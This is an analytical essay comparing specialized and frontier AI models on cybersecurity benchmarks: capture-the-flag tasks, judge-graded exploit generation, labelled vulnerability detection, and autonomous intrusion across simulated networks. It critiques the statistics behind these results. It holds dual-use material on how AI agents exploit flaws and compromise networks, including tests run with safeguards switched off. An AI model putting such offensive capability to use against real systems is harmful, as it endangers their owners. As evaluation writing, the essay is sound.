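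Neither experiment provides much evidence about exploitation specifically. Only 66 of the 323 test tasks involve attacking a program or a website, while more than half involve cryptography or reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does). The training data also contains relatively few exploitation examples, because the models that generated it were bad at exploitation. Without hints, DeepSeek-V3-0324 solved 37.1% of CTF-Dojo's cryptography challenges but only 12.0% of those that required exploiting a compiled program.

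### The frontier models they matched

The abstract of *Cyber-Zero* describes its best model as matching Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3-0324. Claude solved 120 of the 323 tasks (37.2%), and the *Cyber-Zero* model solved 108 (33.4%). The difference of 3.7 points has a standard error of 3.8, so it is not statistically distinguishable from zero. But "matching" is generous, because the confidence interval also includes a lead of 11 points for Claude. Fine-tuning closed about three-quarters of the gap between the original model and Claude.

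The more serious problem is that the team used the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024 for comparison, which was ten months old when the paper appeared. The team also tested the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), but not OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (May 2025).

Even the result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is uncertain. *Cyber-Zero* reports 43.3% and the CTF-Dojo paper reports 39.0%, although the other rivals have identical scores in both. Claude 3.7 leads the Cyber-Zero specialist by 9.9 points if the higher figure is right, with an interval that excludes zero, but by 5.6 points if the lower one is, with an interval that includes zero. The lower figure at least agrees with the CTF-Dojo paper's results for the three groups of tasks.

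CTF-Dojo's abstract makes the more modest claim that its specialist model rivals DeepSeek-V3-0324 (30.3%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (33.4%). These models were more recent, but Gemini 2.5 Flash was Google's cheaper, faster model rather than its best, and DeepSeek-V3-0324 had generated part of the specialist's training data.

Both 32B specialists scored within a few points of DeepSeek-V3-0324, which is roughly what one would expect from training a model to imitate another model's successful runs. Zhuo and colleagues avoided using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as teachers because the companies restrict the use of their output for training. If specialists learn mainly by imitation and the best models can't be used as teachers, specialists will tend to stay behind the frontier.

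### Exploits graded by a language model

*CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, Cisco, June 2026) tested exploit writing more directly. A model receives the public record of a known flaw and writes a short summary and a script meant to demonstrate the flaw. It answers once from a fixed prompt, without an agent harness, and can't run anything or correct its mistakes.

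The team fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on more than 4,500 published flaws with public exploits, after a stronger general model had cleaned up each exploit and added step-by-step reasoning. They tested the result on a separate set of 46 flaws that allow remote code execution (running commands on someone else's machine) and 22 path traversal flaws (reading files outside the permitted folder).

Another model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, compared each answer with a reference exploit and graded it on eight criteria:

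| Criterion | Maximum | Qwen3-8B | Tuned Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aims at the right flaw | 5 | 0.77 | 1.03 |
| Reproducible | 5 | 1.04 | 1.76 |
| Avoids damage to the system | 4 | 1.93 | 2.80 |
| Shows whether it succeeded | 4 | 1.31 | 1.47 |
| Clear logic | 3 | 0.90 | 1.18 |
| Guards against misuse | 2 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Implementation quality | 2 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| Documentation | 1 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
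| Total | 26 | 6.58 | 9.38 |

These scores are for remote code execution. The rise from 6.58 to 9.38 out of 26, a gain of 2.8 marks, is the 42.5% improvement reported in the abstract. About half of the gain comes from avoiding damage, implementation quality and documentation. The score for targeting the right flaw rose by about a quarter of a mark, to 1.03 out of 5. The specialist writes safer and tidier scripts than its parent, but most of them still don't seem to target the flaw very precisely.

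Tuning lowered the model's score on path traversal from 13.53 to 10.18. A lack of examples probably doesn't explain the drop, because path traversal was the third most common type of flaw in the training data. Chen and colleagues suspect that these attacks follow simple patterns that a model can memorize, while remote code execution requires longer reasoning. If so, the tuning may have replaced useful memorized patterns with unnecessary reasoning. Weighting the two results by the number of flaws gives a score of about 8.8 for the parent and 9.6 for the specialist, an improvement of 9% instead of 42.5%. The team also reports the best of many training configurations, and if it chose that configuration by its test scores, even the 9% figure somewhat overstates the improvement.

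Chen and colleagues compared the specialist with 17 untuned general models, including its parent, Qwen3-8B. On remote code execution, o3, released in April 2025, scored highest at 16.96. GPT-5.2, which was also the judge, scored 16.12, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, scored 14.37. The tuning closed about 27% of the gap between Qwen3-8B and o3. An untuned Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters scored 10.44, so moving to a larger model from the same family would have helped more than the tuning did. The test did not include Claude Mythos Preview, which was already available to selected organizations.

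According to the abstract, the specialist also rivals some proprietary models. It outscored two of those tested, the 2024 model GPT-4o (7.09) and GPT-5 (4.10). GPT-5 scored so far below the older o3 that the result can hardly reflect its ability, and in the team's early tests it refused over 82% of exploit requests.

### What a judge can and cannot show

A language-model judge has several advantages. It can grade hundreds of exploits without anyone setting up the vulnerable software, which is often old, hard to install and dangerous to leave running. It can give partial credit, so it can detect differences between weak models that would all score zero if someone ran their exploits. It can also grade things that running a script won't reveal, such as whether the script would damage a customer's system.

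A judge that only reads an exploit's code can't confirm that the exploit works. Exploits can fail because of small details, such as a wrong version number or an incorrect memory address, which the judge can easily miss. A script that fails can still earn marks for being harmless, well documented and logically clear. A judge with a reference solution may also mark down a script that works by a different method.

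Using the same judge to help choose a teacher for training creates a further problem. Chen and colleagues identified Kimi-K2.5, another general model, as an especially suitable teacher partly because of its scores in this test. A student that imitates a teacher the judge scores highly may pick up the style that earns those scores, whether or not its exploits improve. The judge also graded itself and another OpenAI model, and these took the top two places. Judges have various known biases, so I would not read anything into small differences at the top of the ranking.

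Chen and colleagues accept most of this. They recommend running the exploit as the main test of correctness and using the judge for secondary qualities like completeness.

Running an exploit shows whether it works, but not whether it followed the planned attack. *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is Now Our Best Hacking Model* (Tsarimi, 2026) describes a test by the security vendor Enclave in which a general model gained code execution on all 11 vulnerable targets and on none of the four repaired ones. When Enclave read the commands, it found that only six of the 11 exploits had followed the planned attack and five had found another way in. ExploitGym includes a transcript check for the same reason. It seems best to run the exploit first and then have a judge or a person work out how it succeeded. Chen and colleagues' specialist was scored without running its exploits, so nobody knows whether its 42.5%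 better score means 42.5% more working exploits, or any more at all.

### apex-flash-1

The security company Cantina, with Yeta Labs, released apex-flash-1 in October 2026. It is much larger than the specialists above and was trained differently. It is based on GLM-5.3-Flash, an open general model from the Chinese company Z.ai. NVIDIA's *GLM-5.3 Flash* lists that model at 320 billion parameters, with 18 billion active at a time. The details about apex-flash-1 come from Le Fil IA's *Un modèle ouvert peut-il faire de la recherche en sécurité ?* (2026), a machine-written French summary of a news article, so they deserve a little more caution than the figures above.

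Cantina trained a model with reinforcement learning on 150 tasks built from 50 real vulnerability cases. Each case appears in three versions: without source code, with source code, and with both source code and guidance. Nearly three-quarters of the cases concern permissions and identity, such as a user being able to access another user's data. The agent trained in Codex, OpenAI's coding harness. The model learns from its own successful attempts, so its ability isn't limited by a teacher's.

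The test consists of 60 tasks from 20 further cases, and Cantina ran each model once:

| Model | Tasks solved | Total cost | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash (parent) | 36 (60.0%) | $4.56 | $0.13 |
| apex-flash-1 | 40 (66.7%) | $2.38 | $0.06 |
| Claude Opus 5, "High" setting | 43 (71.7%) | $74.68 | $1.74 |

It's tempting to read this as a specialist most of the way from its parent to a frontier model from the same year. The test is far too small for that. If the 60 tasks were independent, the standard error of the gap between specialist and parent would be

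$$\sqrt{\frac{0.667\times0.333}{60}+\frac{0.600\times0.400}{60}}\approx 0.088$$

or 8.8 points, for a gap of 6.7. The 95% interval runs from about −11 to +24. Opus leads the specialist by 5.0 points with a standard error of 8.4, which gives an interval from about −12 to +22.

And the tasks are not independent. Three versions of the same flaw are likely to stand or fall together, since an agent that understands the flaw in one version has a good chance in the others. With three tasks per case and a correlation of one half between them (a guess, but a reasonable one), the correction from the first section is

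$$\sqrt{1+(3-1)\times 0.5}\approx 1.41$$

and the standard errors grow to about 12 points for both gaps. In the extreme case, where all three versions always have the same outcome, the test would amount to 20 tasks.

All three models attempted the same tasks, but even a task-by-task comparison would not make the result statistically convincing. At best, the specialist solved every task its parent solved and four more. If the two models were equally good, a 4–0 split in either direction would still happen one time in eight. For Opus and the specialist, the best case is a 3–0 split, which would happen one time in four. Clustering weakens the evidence further. An unpaired comparison would need about 800 independent tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 6.7 points.

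The data are compatible with no improvement from the tuning, but also with a real improvement of 15 or 20 points, so they don't show that the tuning failed.

The harness adds another uncertainty. If Cantina also ran the test in Codex, the specialist, unlike its parent, had been trained in that harness. Opus might also have done better in a harness Anthropic built for it.

### What the costs mean

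Opus scored five points higher than apex-flash-1 but cost 29 times as much per solved task. The three additional tasks it solved cost about $24 each. Even if Opus really is better, many companies would accept the lower score to save that much.

Most of the saving, however, comes from the parent model, GLM-5.3-Flash, which already cost about one-fourteenth as much per solved task as Opus. Tuning halved that cost. The specialist and its parent are the same size, so if Cantina priced them the same way, the specialist must have used about half as many tokens per solved task. It may take shorter routes to the answer, or it may give up sooner on hard tasks.

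Tuning doesn't always make a model cheaper to run. Counting only successful runs, the 32B specialist in *Cyber-Zero* cost $0.59 in total, or 0.55 cents per solved task, while its parent cost $0.23, or 0.32 cents per solved task. The specialist solved more tasks, but each one cost more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $22.16, or 18 cents per solved task, so here too the large saving came from using a small open model.

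According to Le Fil IA, the full-precision version of apex-flash-1 needs about 640 GB of graphics memory, which means a server with several expensive chips. For a team that runs a few scans a week, hosting the model on its own hardware could easily cost more than paying Anthropic, so privacy is a stronger reason to do it than cost.

### How much came from the parent

One way to divide the credit between the parent model and the tuning is to calculate the parent's score as a fraction of the specialist's. Another, used for GPT-5.5-Cyber, is to calculate the share of the parent's failures that the tuning fixed. Chen and colleagues' model was graded in marks rather than solved tasks, so the equivalent is the share of the parent's missing marks that it gained.

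| Specialist | Parent | Specialist | Frontier model | Parent's score as share of specialist's | Parent's failures fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber-Zero 32B | 22.0% | 33.4% | 37.2% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024) | 66% | 15% |
| CTF-Dojo 32B | 22.0% | 31.9% | 37.2% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024) | 69% | 13% |
| Chen and colleagues, remote code execution | 6.58 of 26 | 9.38 of 26 | 16.96 of 26 (o3, April 2025) | 70% | 14% |
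| apex-flash-1 | 60.0% | 66.7% | 71.7% (Claude Opus 5, 2026) | 90% | 17% |

The parent model accounts for about two-thirds of the tuned model's score in the capture-the-flag experiments and nine-tenths for apex-flash-1. On path traversal, tuning made performance worse, as the untuned Qwen3-8B did better than the specialist.

The parent's share is high for apex-flash-1 mainly because Z.ai had already made the GLM-5.3 family strong at security work, which left less for the specialist's developer to add. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Z.ai held back the weights of the flagship GLM-5.3 until vetted security partners had spent two weeks evaluating its safety.

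The last column is more surprising, because tuning fixed about one failure in seven in all four experiments, even though they used three different parent models and three different tests. I suspect this is partly coincidence, because the figure for apex-flash-1 could just as well be zero or 50%, and marks from a judge are not equivalent to solved tasks. GPT-5.5-Cyber fixed a similar share, 18% to 21%. OpenAegis fixed 40% of its parent's failures on CyberGym, but some of its training tasks came from the same source as the test.

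Even the smaller share of the improvement that is due to fine-tuning is only partly security knowledge. In the Cyber-Zero models, some of it comes from learning to stop repeating failed commands, and in Chen and colleagues' model, a good part comes from writing tidier, less destructive code. Newer general models may well improve at both without security training.

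## Tests of vulnerability finding on labelled code

Exploitation tests usually start from a known flaw. To test whether a model can find flaws itself, researchers usually have it judge whether code is vulnerable, mostly one function at a time, and compare its answers with existing labels. In many tests, the model must also identify the type of flaw using the numbered categories of the CWE list, a public catalogue of weakness types. The labels usually come from a project's history, with a function labelled vulnerable as it stood before a security patch and harmless after it.

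These tests don't require running the code, so they are cheap enough for a tester to try a dozen models on thousands of functions. They have also produced some of the best published results for specialized models against frontier models.

### Scoring a verdict

A vulnerable function that the model flags is a true positive (TP), and one that it passes is a false negative (FN). A harmless function is a false positive (FP) if the model flags it and a true negative (TN) if not. Three measures follow:

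$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP}\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}\qquad \text{false positive rate}=\frac{FP}{FP+TN}$$

Precision is the share of the model's alarms that are real, and recall is the share of real flaws it catches. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low if either is low. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for spotting vulnerable functions and one for spotting harmless ones.

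A model's score depends heavily on the measure used. On a test with equal numbers of vulnerable and harmless functions, a model that flags every function has a recall of 100% and a respectable-looking F1 of 67%, but a macro-F1 of only 33%.

When a test asks for the type of flaw, a model that spots the flaw but names a closely related category usually gets no credit. This favours models trained on similarly labelled data, because they have learned which of several plausible categories the labellers tend to choose.

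### PrimeVul and the earlier specialists

The first specialists were small language models fine-tuned to classify code as vulnerable or not, and for some years their scores looked good. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, showed that much of this apparent success came from bad data. They checked 50 functions labelled vulnerable in CodeXGLUE, a widely used dataset, and found that only 24% were. An earlier team had found a figure of 25% for another dataset, BigVul. The datasets labelled every function changed by a security patch as vulnerable, but patches often change other things, such as the spacing or the way other code calls the repaired function. Some test functions were also exact copies of training functions, up to 18.9% in one dataset.

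Ding and colleagues built PrimeVul to fix these problems. It has 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 harmless functions, and 86% to 92% of its labels are correct, depending on the labelling method. Models train on older code and are tested on newer code, with no exact copies shared between the training and test sets. A fine-tuned StarCoder2 model with seven billion parameters had an F1 of 68.26% on BigVul and 3.09% on PrimeVul.

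The specialized and general models of 2024 both did badly on PrimeVul. Even with step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 did no better than guessing when it had to tell vulnerable functions from their repaired versions.

What had the tuned models learned, if not to recognize flaws? Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics*, compared them with a classifier that never reads the code as such. It sees only 23 simple measurements of each function, such as the number of loops, parameters and pointer operations. These are the F1 scores on PrimeVul:

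| Detector | Trained on PrimeVul | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder, the best tuned language model | Yes | 20.7% |
| Classifier using 23 code measurements | Yes | 20.3% |
| StarCoder 2, tuned | Yes | 17.1% |
| GPT-4o | No | 5.3% |
| Random guessing | No | 4.4% |

The best specialist and a program that counts loops both score four times as high as the general model. A tuned model can therefore beat a frontier model on a labelled dataset just by learning typical features of that dataset's vulnerable functions, such as length and complexity. Weissberg and colleagues also found that changing one of the measurements tended to shift the language models' predictions proportionally, which suggests that the models rely on this kind of information.

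StarCoder 2's F1 of 17.1% is far above the 3.09% that Ding and colleagues reported for a model of the same family and about the same size. F1 on data this imbalanced evidently depends a lot on training details and on how readily the detector flags code as vulnerable.

In a 2026 statement, their institute, BIFOLD, attributed recent progress in AI vulnerability detection more to tools and environments than to the models. That may be right, but the experiment can't establish it, because all the models in it are old and none reasons at length before answering.

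### VulnLLM-R

Researchers then tried teaching specialist models to reason about the code before giving a verdict. *Boosting Vulnerability Detection of LLMs via Curriculum Preference Optimization* (2025), for example, reports accuracy gains of 12% to 23% on PrimeVul and SVEN, a smaller hand-checked dataset. The most detailed comparison with general models is in *VulnLLM-R* (2025), by Nie, Li and colleagues at four American universities, who built the specialist they tested.

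VulnLLM-R was trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general model with seven billion parameters. Its training set has about 13,000 code samples in Python, C and C++, roughly half of them vulnerable. Training on PrimeVul as published gave poor results. The team found that many PrimeVul samples were mislabelled or lacked the surrounding code needed to tell whether they were vulnerable, and filtered them out. In one case, the "repaired" function still contained a flaw, which later got its own CVE entry.

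The training then went as follows:

1. Two larger open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, each analysed every sample eight times. The team kept the shortest analysis that reached the right answer.
2. Where all the attempts failed, the team wrote short rules for the type of flaw involved, such as checking that a pointer isn't null before use, and asked again. The 73 rules yielded about 30% more usable data. The specialist never saw them, only the analyses they produced.
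3. The team fine-tuned the small model on the full analyses, then on summaries of them, which taught it to reason briefly.

At test time, VulnLLM-R analyzes a function four times, lists candidate types of flaw, and then chooses from that list or answers that the function has no flaw.

Reinforcement learning didn't help. After it, the model missed far more of the vulnerable functions, calling them harmless. Nie and colleagues suspect the reward caused this, because full marks required both detecting a flaw and naming its type, which made "harmless" the safer answer. Adding general reasoning data on mathematics, science and coding didn't help either, which is some evidence that the security content of the training mattered, not just practice at reasoning.

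VulnLLM-R had a higher F1 score than every model it was compared with: its two teachers, its untuned parent, and two commercial models, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its scores differ between two tables in the paper: 0.72 or 0.73 for Python, 0.74 or 0.60 for C and C++, and 0.87 or 0.85 for Java. The large difference for C and C++ may be because one table includes longer samples that span several functions. The paper shows the other models' scores only in a bar chart, so the size of the lead is hard to check.

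VulnLLM-R beat its teachers, whereas the specialists in the capture-the-flag experiments ended up about level with theirs. Keeping only correct analyses and adding human-written rules gave VulnLLM-R something that neither teacher had. But some of its gain could come from familiarity with the datasets' labelling patterns, which the untuned models had no chance to learn.

The win over the commercial models should be discounted for other reasons too. When the paper appeared in December 2025, o3 had been out for eight months and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for ten. All the models received the same prompts, but it isn't clear that the commercial models also got the four preliminary looks. Three-quarters of the 7,751 test samples are Java programs from Juliet, a synthetic test suite whose C programs were part of the training data. Nie and colleagues correctly treat Java as an unseen language, but the style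 of the test programs may have been partly familiar from training.

The most interesting result is a comparison with a second specialist, which the team trained on the same task but without reasoning:

| Test | VulnLLM-R | Version without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Python, all types of flaw | 0.723 | 0.797 |
| Python, types not in training | 0.719 | 0.497 |
| C, all types of flaw | 0.737 | 0.784 |
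| C, types not in training | 0.776 | 0.683 |
| Java | 0.870 | 0.727 |

The version without reasoning is better on the full Python and C tests and worse on every unfamiliar group, as one would expect if it had learned the kind of surface patterns Weissberg and colleagues describe. Some of these groups must be small, since the whole Python test has only 142 functions. Still, the results suggest that the specialist that scores higher on an ordinary test, drawn from the same sources as the training data, can do worse on new code.

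The choice of parent matters here too. With the newer Qwen3-8B as the parent, the same training raised the Python score from 0.730 to 0.798. *LLMs in Code Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) reports that fine-tuning beat prompting for every model and task tested, but that when prompted, general models did nearly as well as models specialized in code.

### A specialist against six frontier models

Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (May 2026) tested newer frontier models in *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*. They argue that security needs its own foundation models, and they built the specialized model that won, SuperIntel Defense-LLM, by further training an open model with 80 billion parameters. They also report a separate test on running web applications, but only the function-level test compares the models directly.

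The test uses 150 functions in C, Java and Python from the VulnLLM-R test data, 78 vulnerable and 72 harmless. A true positive requires the model to name the exact CWE category. The last column, which is not from the paper, shows what each model's precision would be if only one function in 100 were vulnerable.

| Model | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | Reported F1 | Precision at 1 in 100 |
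|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperIntel Defense-LLM | 90.4% | 84.6% | 9.7% | 0.873 | 8.1% |
| Codex 5.3 | 85.3% | 82.1% | 15.3% | 0.833 | 5.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% | 89.7% | 27.8% | 0.811 | 3.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 73.2% | 91.0% | 36.1% | 0.774 | 2.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.9% | 92.3% | 43.1% | 0.742 | 2.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.0% | 89.7% | 45.8% | 0.714 | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.7% | 74.4% | 33.3% | 0.705 | 2.2% |

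The paper calls its summary score F1, but the figures fit macro-F1. Sonnet 4.6 found 72 of the 78 flaws and raised 31 false alarms, which gives an ordinary F1 of 0.796 and a macro-F1 of 0.742. The models rank in the same order on both scores, but the specialist leads Sonnet by 8 points on ordinary F1 and by 13 on macro-F1.

Ranking by recall nearly reverses the order of the table. Sonnet comes first and the specialist fifth, ahead of only Codex and GPT-5.4. Dahiya and colleagues trained the specialist to answer "harmless" when in doubt, so much of its advantage over the models in the middle of the table comes from accepting more missed vulnerabilities in exchange for fewer false alarms. A prompt that told Sonnet to flag only what it was sure of might have narrowed the gap. Caution alone can't explain the specialist's lead over Codex, because the specialist did better on both kinds of error.

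The specialist's lead over Codex is very small. It got 131 of the 150 functions right and Codex got 125, a gap of 4 points with a standard error of 4.1, so the 95% interval runs from about −4 to +12. The specialist had 7 false positives and Codex had 11. The 6-point lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro is also within sampling error, but the leads over Opus (9 points) and Sonnet (12 points) are not. VulnLLM-R's full test set is about 50 times as large as this sample, and running all of it would have reduced the standard error of the gap with Codex to about 0.6 points.

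The test also leaves out the model the specialist was trained from, whose score would have shown how much the security training added, and VulnLLM-R, the obvious rival among specialists. Dahiya and colleagues tried to include Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos, but Anthropic's systems denied the requests as a security risk. GPT-5.4, which came last, ran without reasoning, unlike the other frontier models.

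The test data may also overlap with the specialist's training data. The specialist was trained partly on material based on published CVEs, which are also the source of many test functions. It made no errors in Java, where the test programs are synthetic and have been public for years.

The specialist used 218 tokens per function, compared with 572 for Codex and 3,961 for Sonnet. A company screening a very large amount of code might choose it for its lower token use, even if it were only as accurate as Codex.

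### When vulnerable code is rare

About half of the functions in this test are vulnerable. In real software hardly any are, and this changes what the scores mean. If a share $\pi$ of functions is vulnerable, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{recall}\times\pi}{\text{recall}\times\pi+\text{false positive rate}\times(1-\pi)}$$

In a set of 10,000 functions, 100 of them vulnerable, the specialist would find about 85 of the flaws. It would also flag 9.7% of the 9,900 harmless functions, producing about 960 false alarms. Its precision would therefore be about 8% rather than 90%, and a reviewer would have to read about 12 of its reports to find one flaw. Codex would do worse, finding about 82 flaws and raising about 1,510 false alarms, for a precision of about 5%.

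A reasonable guess is that one function in 100 is vulnerable in real code. In PrimeVul the rate is about 3 in 100. The five software projects on which Nie and colleagues tried VulnLLM-R contain 25 known flaws in 8,826 functions, or roughly one in 350. At one in 350, the SuperIntel specialist's precision would be about 2%.

F1 falls in the same way. The specialist's ordinary F1 of 0.87 would drop to about 0.15 if one in 100 samples were vulnerable, even with the model unchanged. An F1 of 0.7 or 0.8 on a balanced test therefore doesn't show a fourfold improvement over the 0.2 that tuned models reach on PrimeVul.

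If one function in 100 is vulnerable, the specialist would need a false positive rate of about 0.85% for half of its alarms to be real, which is less than a tenth of its measured rate. A test with 72 harmless functions is far too small to show a rate that low, since even a model with no false alarms on it could have a true rate of 4%. Ding and colleagues proposed setting the detector to flag at most 0.5% of harmless functions, then measuring the share of flaws it misses. This would be a much better basis than F1 for comparing specialists with frontier models, but it needs thousands of harmless functions and a model that outputs confidence scores.

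### Other kinds of code

Most of these results concern C, Java and Python. *Large language models for vulnerability detection* (Kouliaridis, Karopoulos and Kambourakis, 2026) compared 11 open and proprietary models on four public benchmarks covering Android apps, software for connected devices and blockchain contracts. Several models did well in particular areas, but none led on all four benchmarks, according to The News International's *No single AI model wins at vulnerability detection* (2026). The researchers, from the University of the Aegean and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommend choosing a model by the type of code.

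The result may not fully support that advice. If one model were the best and had a 60% chance of coming first on each benchmark, it would still lead on all four only 13% of the time. The journal received the paper in August 2025, so most of the models are probably from that year or earlier. Still, the study does not promote a product, and it is a good reason not to assume that a specialized model's win on C functions carries over to smart contracts.

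Scores also vary with the prompt and from run to run. The Berlin University Alliance describes a 2026 workshop study in which Claude Opus 4.6 detected about 63% of vulnerabilities, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 and the open model MiniMax M2.5 each detected about 48%. Focused prompts generally worked better than open-ended ones, and the models sometimes gave different answers when rerun. The researchers also saw many false positives. The detection rates measure only recall, so they don't show which model is the most useful.

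### From one function to a whole project

In a labelled test, someone has already chosen the code the model examines. For some of VulnLLM-R's samples, the team ran the program on an input that crashes it, then collected the functions involved in the crash and those the patch later changed. A model searching for an unknown flaw doesn't have a crash to narrow down which code to examine.

The vendor Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* tested five general models on a full source file from the OpenBSD operating system that contained a known flaw, running each model eight times. The models named the right function as their main finding in only one of the 40 runs and mentioned it as a secondary finding in ten more. Qwen3.6-plus accounted for eight of these 11 runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro never mentioned the function. The test covered only one flaw in one file, and a whole project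 has thousands of files. Results from isolated snippets, such as those the vendor AISLE has published, are therefore weak evidence of how well models search larger bodies of code.

Isolated functions can also be too hard to judge, because both the model's judgment and the label depend on context that the test may not supply. VulnLLM-R flagged a function that checks whether a file exists and then opens it, because an attacker might swap the file in between. The files are probably in a protected system directory where an attacker can't do that, but the function alone doesn't show this.

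Nie and colleagues tried to close this gap with an agent that goes through a project function by function, shows the model how the program reaches each one, and lets it look up other functions. They ran it with VulnLLM-R, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on five projects with flaws from a US government competition. The tests produced many false alarms. In FreeRDP, a remote-desktop program with 3,347 functions to check and two known flaws, Claude flagged 1,834 functions and o3 wrongly flagged 1,057. VulnLLM-R had the lowest false positive rate of the three.

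The commercial models found somewhat more of the flaws, mainly in the web server Nginx. Nie and colleagues suspect that these models had already learned Nginx's code in training, since they got some cases right without seeing the relevant parts. The scoring may also have helped them. A flaw counted as found if the model flagged any function that the official patch changed, so a model that flagged 55% of functions at random would be credited with at least 55% of the flaws. The specialist had an advantage too, because the team had trained it further on transcripts from this same agent, with o3 as the teacher model. The specialist later found 15 previously unknown flaws in current versions of five popular projects.

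*Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) criticizes existing evaluations for ignoring the model's reasoning, so a model can get credit for a correct verdict even when its explanation is wrong. CyberGym avoids this problem by requiring the model to crash the program instead of giving a verdict.

Which model is better also depends on whether an agent can test the alarms it raises. On the 10,000 functions above, Sonnet would find about 92 flaws and the specialist 85, but Sonnet would raise some 3,300 more alarms, or more than 400 for each additional flaw. No human team would accept that ratio, but it might be acceptable if an agent could test each alarm automatically for a few cents. Sonnet's higher recall would then be worth more than the specialist's precision.

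## Tests of intrusion across simulated networks

Exploiting one flaw usually gets an attacker into one machine, but the valuable data is often on another, and reaching it can take dozens more steps. The best general models can now take over some test networks without help, whereas developers of specialized models have mostly tested them on single machines or in simplified simulations.

### What a network demands of an agent

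The Last Ones is a cyber range from the UK's AI Security Institute. The agent starts without any passwords and, according to The Decoder, must find weaknesses, steal credentials, move from machine to machine and reach a protected database. The network has about 20 machines, divided into four subnets. The institute counts 32 steps in the attack and estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

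A range requires far more planning and memory than a capture-the-flag puzzle, though both take several steps. A password found early may open a machine that the agent doesn't reach until twenty steps later. Scanning tools print more text than a small model can fit in its context window, so the agent or its harness has to choose what to keep. Different stages also need different tools.

Small errors add up too. If an agent gets each step right 96% of the time and never retries, it will finish 32 steps in 27% of its runs. A slightly more reliable agent does more than twice as well:

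$$0.96^{32}\approx 0.27\qquad 0.984^{32}\approx 0.60$$

Recovering from errors helps even more. If the first agent noticed each failure and retried once with the same odds, it would get through each step 99.84% of the time and finish 95% of its runs. Real steps aren't independent or equally hard, but the arithmetic shows why a modest difference in reliability on a range can look like a huge difference in ability.

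*Pentest-R1* (Kong, Hu et al., 2025) tested three general models on intrusion tasks and found that they frequently failed because they couldn't recover from a failed command, manage a plan with many steps or interpret the system's responses.

### General models on The Last Ones

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. According to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it did so in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 came next, averaging 16. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit.

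Published counts for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 conflict. The Decoder reports two completions in ten attempts for GPT-5.5. Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance* reports three for GPT-5.5 and two for Mythos Preview. The AI Security Institute's own later post, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, resolves most of the conflict. It reports 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5 and 6 of 10 for a later version of Mythos Preview. The Decoder's figure is probably an earlier count. Developments Today's figure for Mythos Preview matches neither of the institute's figures, and the outlet may have swapped the two models' scores.

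The best current comparison is therefore six completions against three, which is weak evidence that Mythos Preview is better. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least this large would arise about 37% of the time. The newer checkpoint was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an attack on industrial control systems, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier checkpoint had failed there, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems.

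The range still reveals differences between models that the institute's single tasks no longer detect. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, the newer Mythos Preview succeeded every time on the six longest single tasks, which would each take an expert at least eight hours, and GPT-5.5 did so on five. Neither model reliably completes The Last Ones, even with forty times as many tokens.

### Zero Energy and CyScenarioBench

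The Last Ones is a small, deliberately vulnerable network. Zero Energy, the AI Security Institute's newer range, is harder. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a corporate network whose design had passed a security review and that had no planted attack route.

GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the simulated network in all 12 runs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, and that GPT-5.6 Sol, the control, failed every time. With only 12 runs, GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate could be as low as about 74%, but sampling error could not plausibly explain the difference from Sol. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing.

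Three conditions made the test easier than a real attack:

- The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards.
- No security team was watching or responding.
- A mistake in the setup gave the agent an unintended foothold.

The mistake matters most for interpreting the result, because the range was supposed to test whether a model could find its own way in. It matters less for the comparison between models, because if Sol's runs contained the same mistake, Sol failed despite it.

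All three were general models. The institute did not include GPT-6 Cyber, so Zero Energy shows rapid progress between generations of general models but does not compare them with a specialized one.

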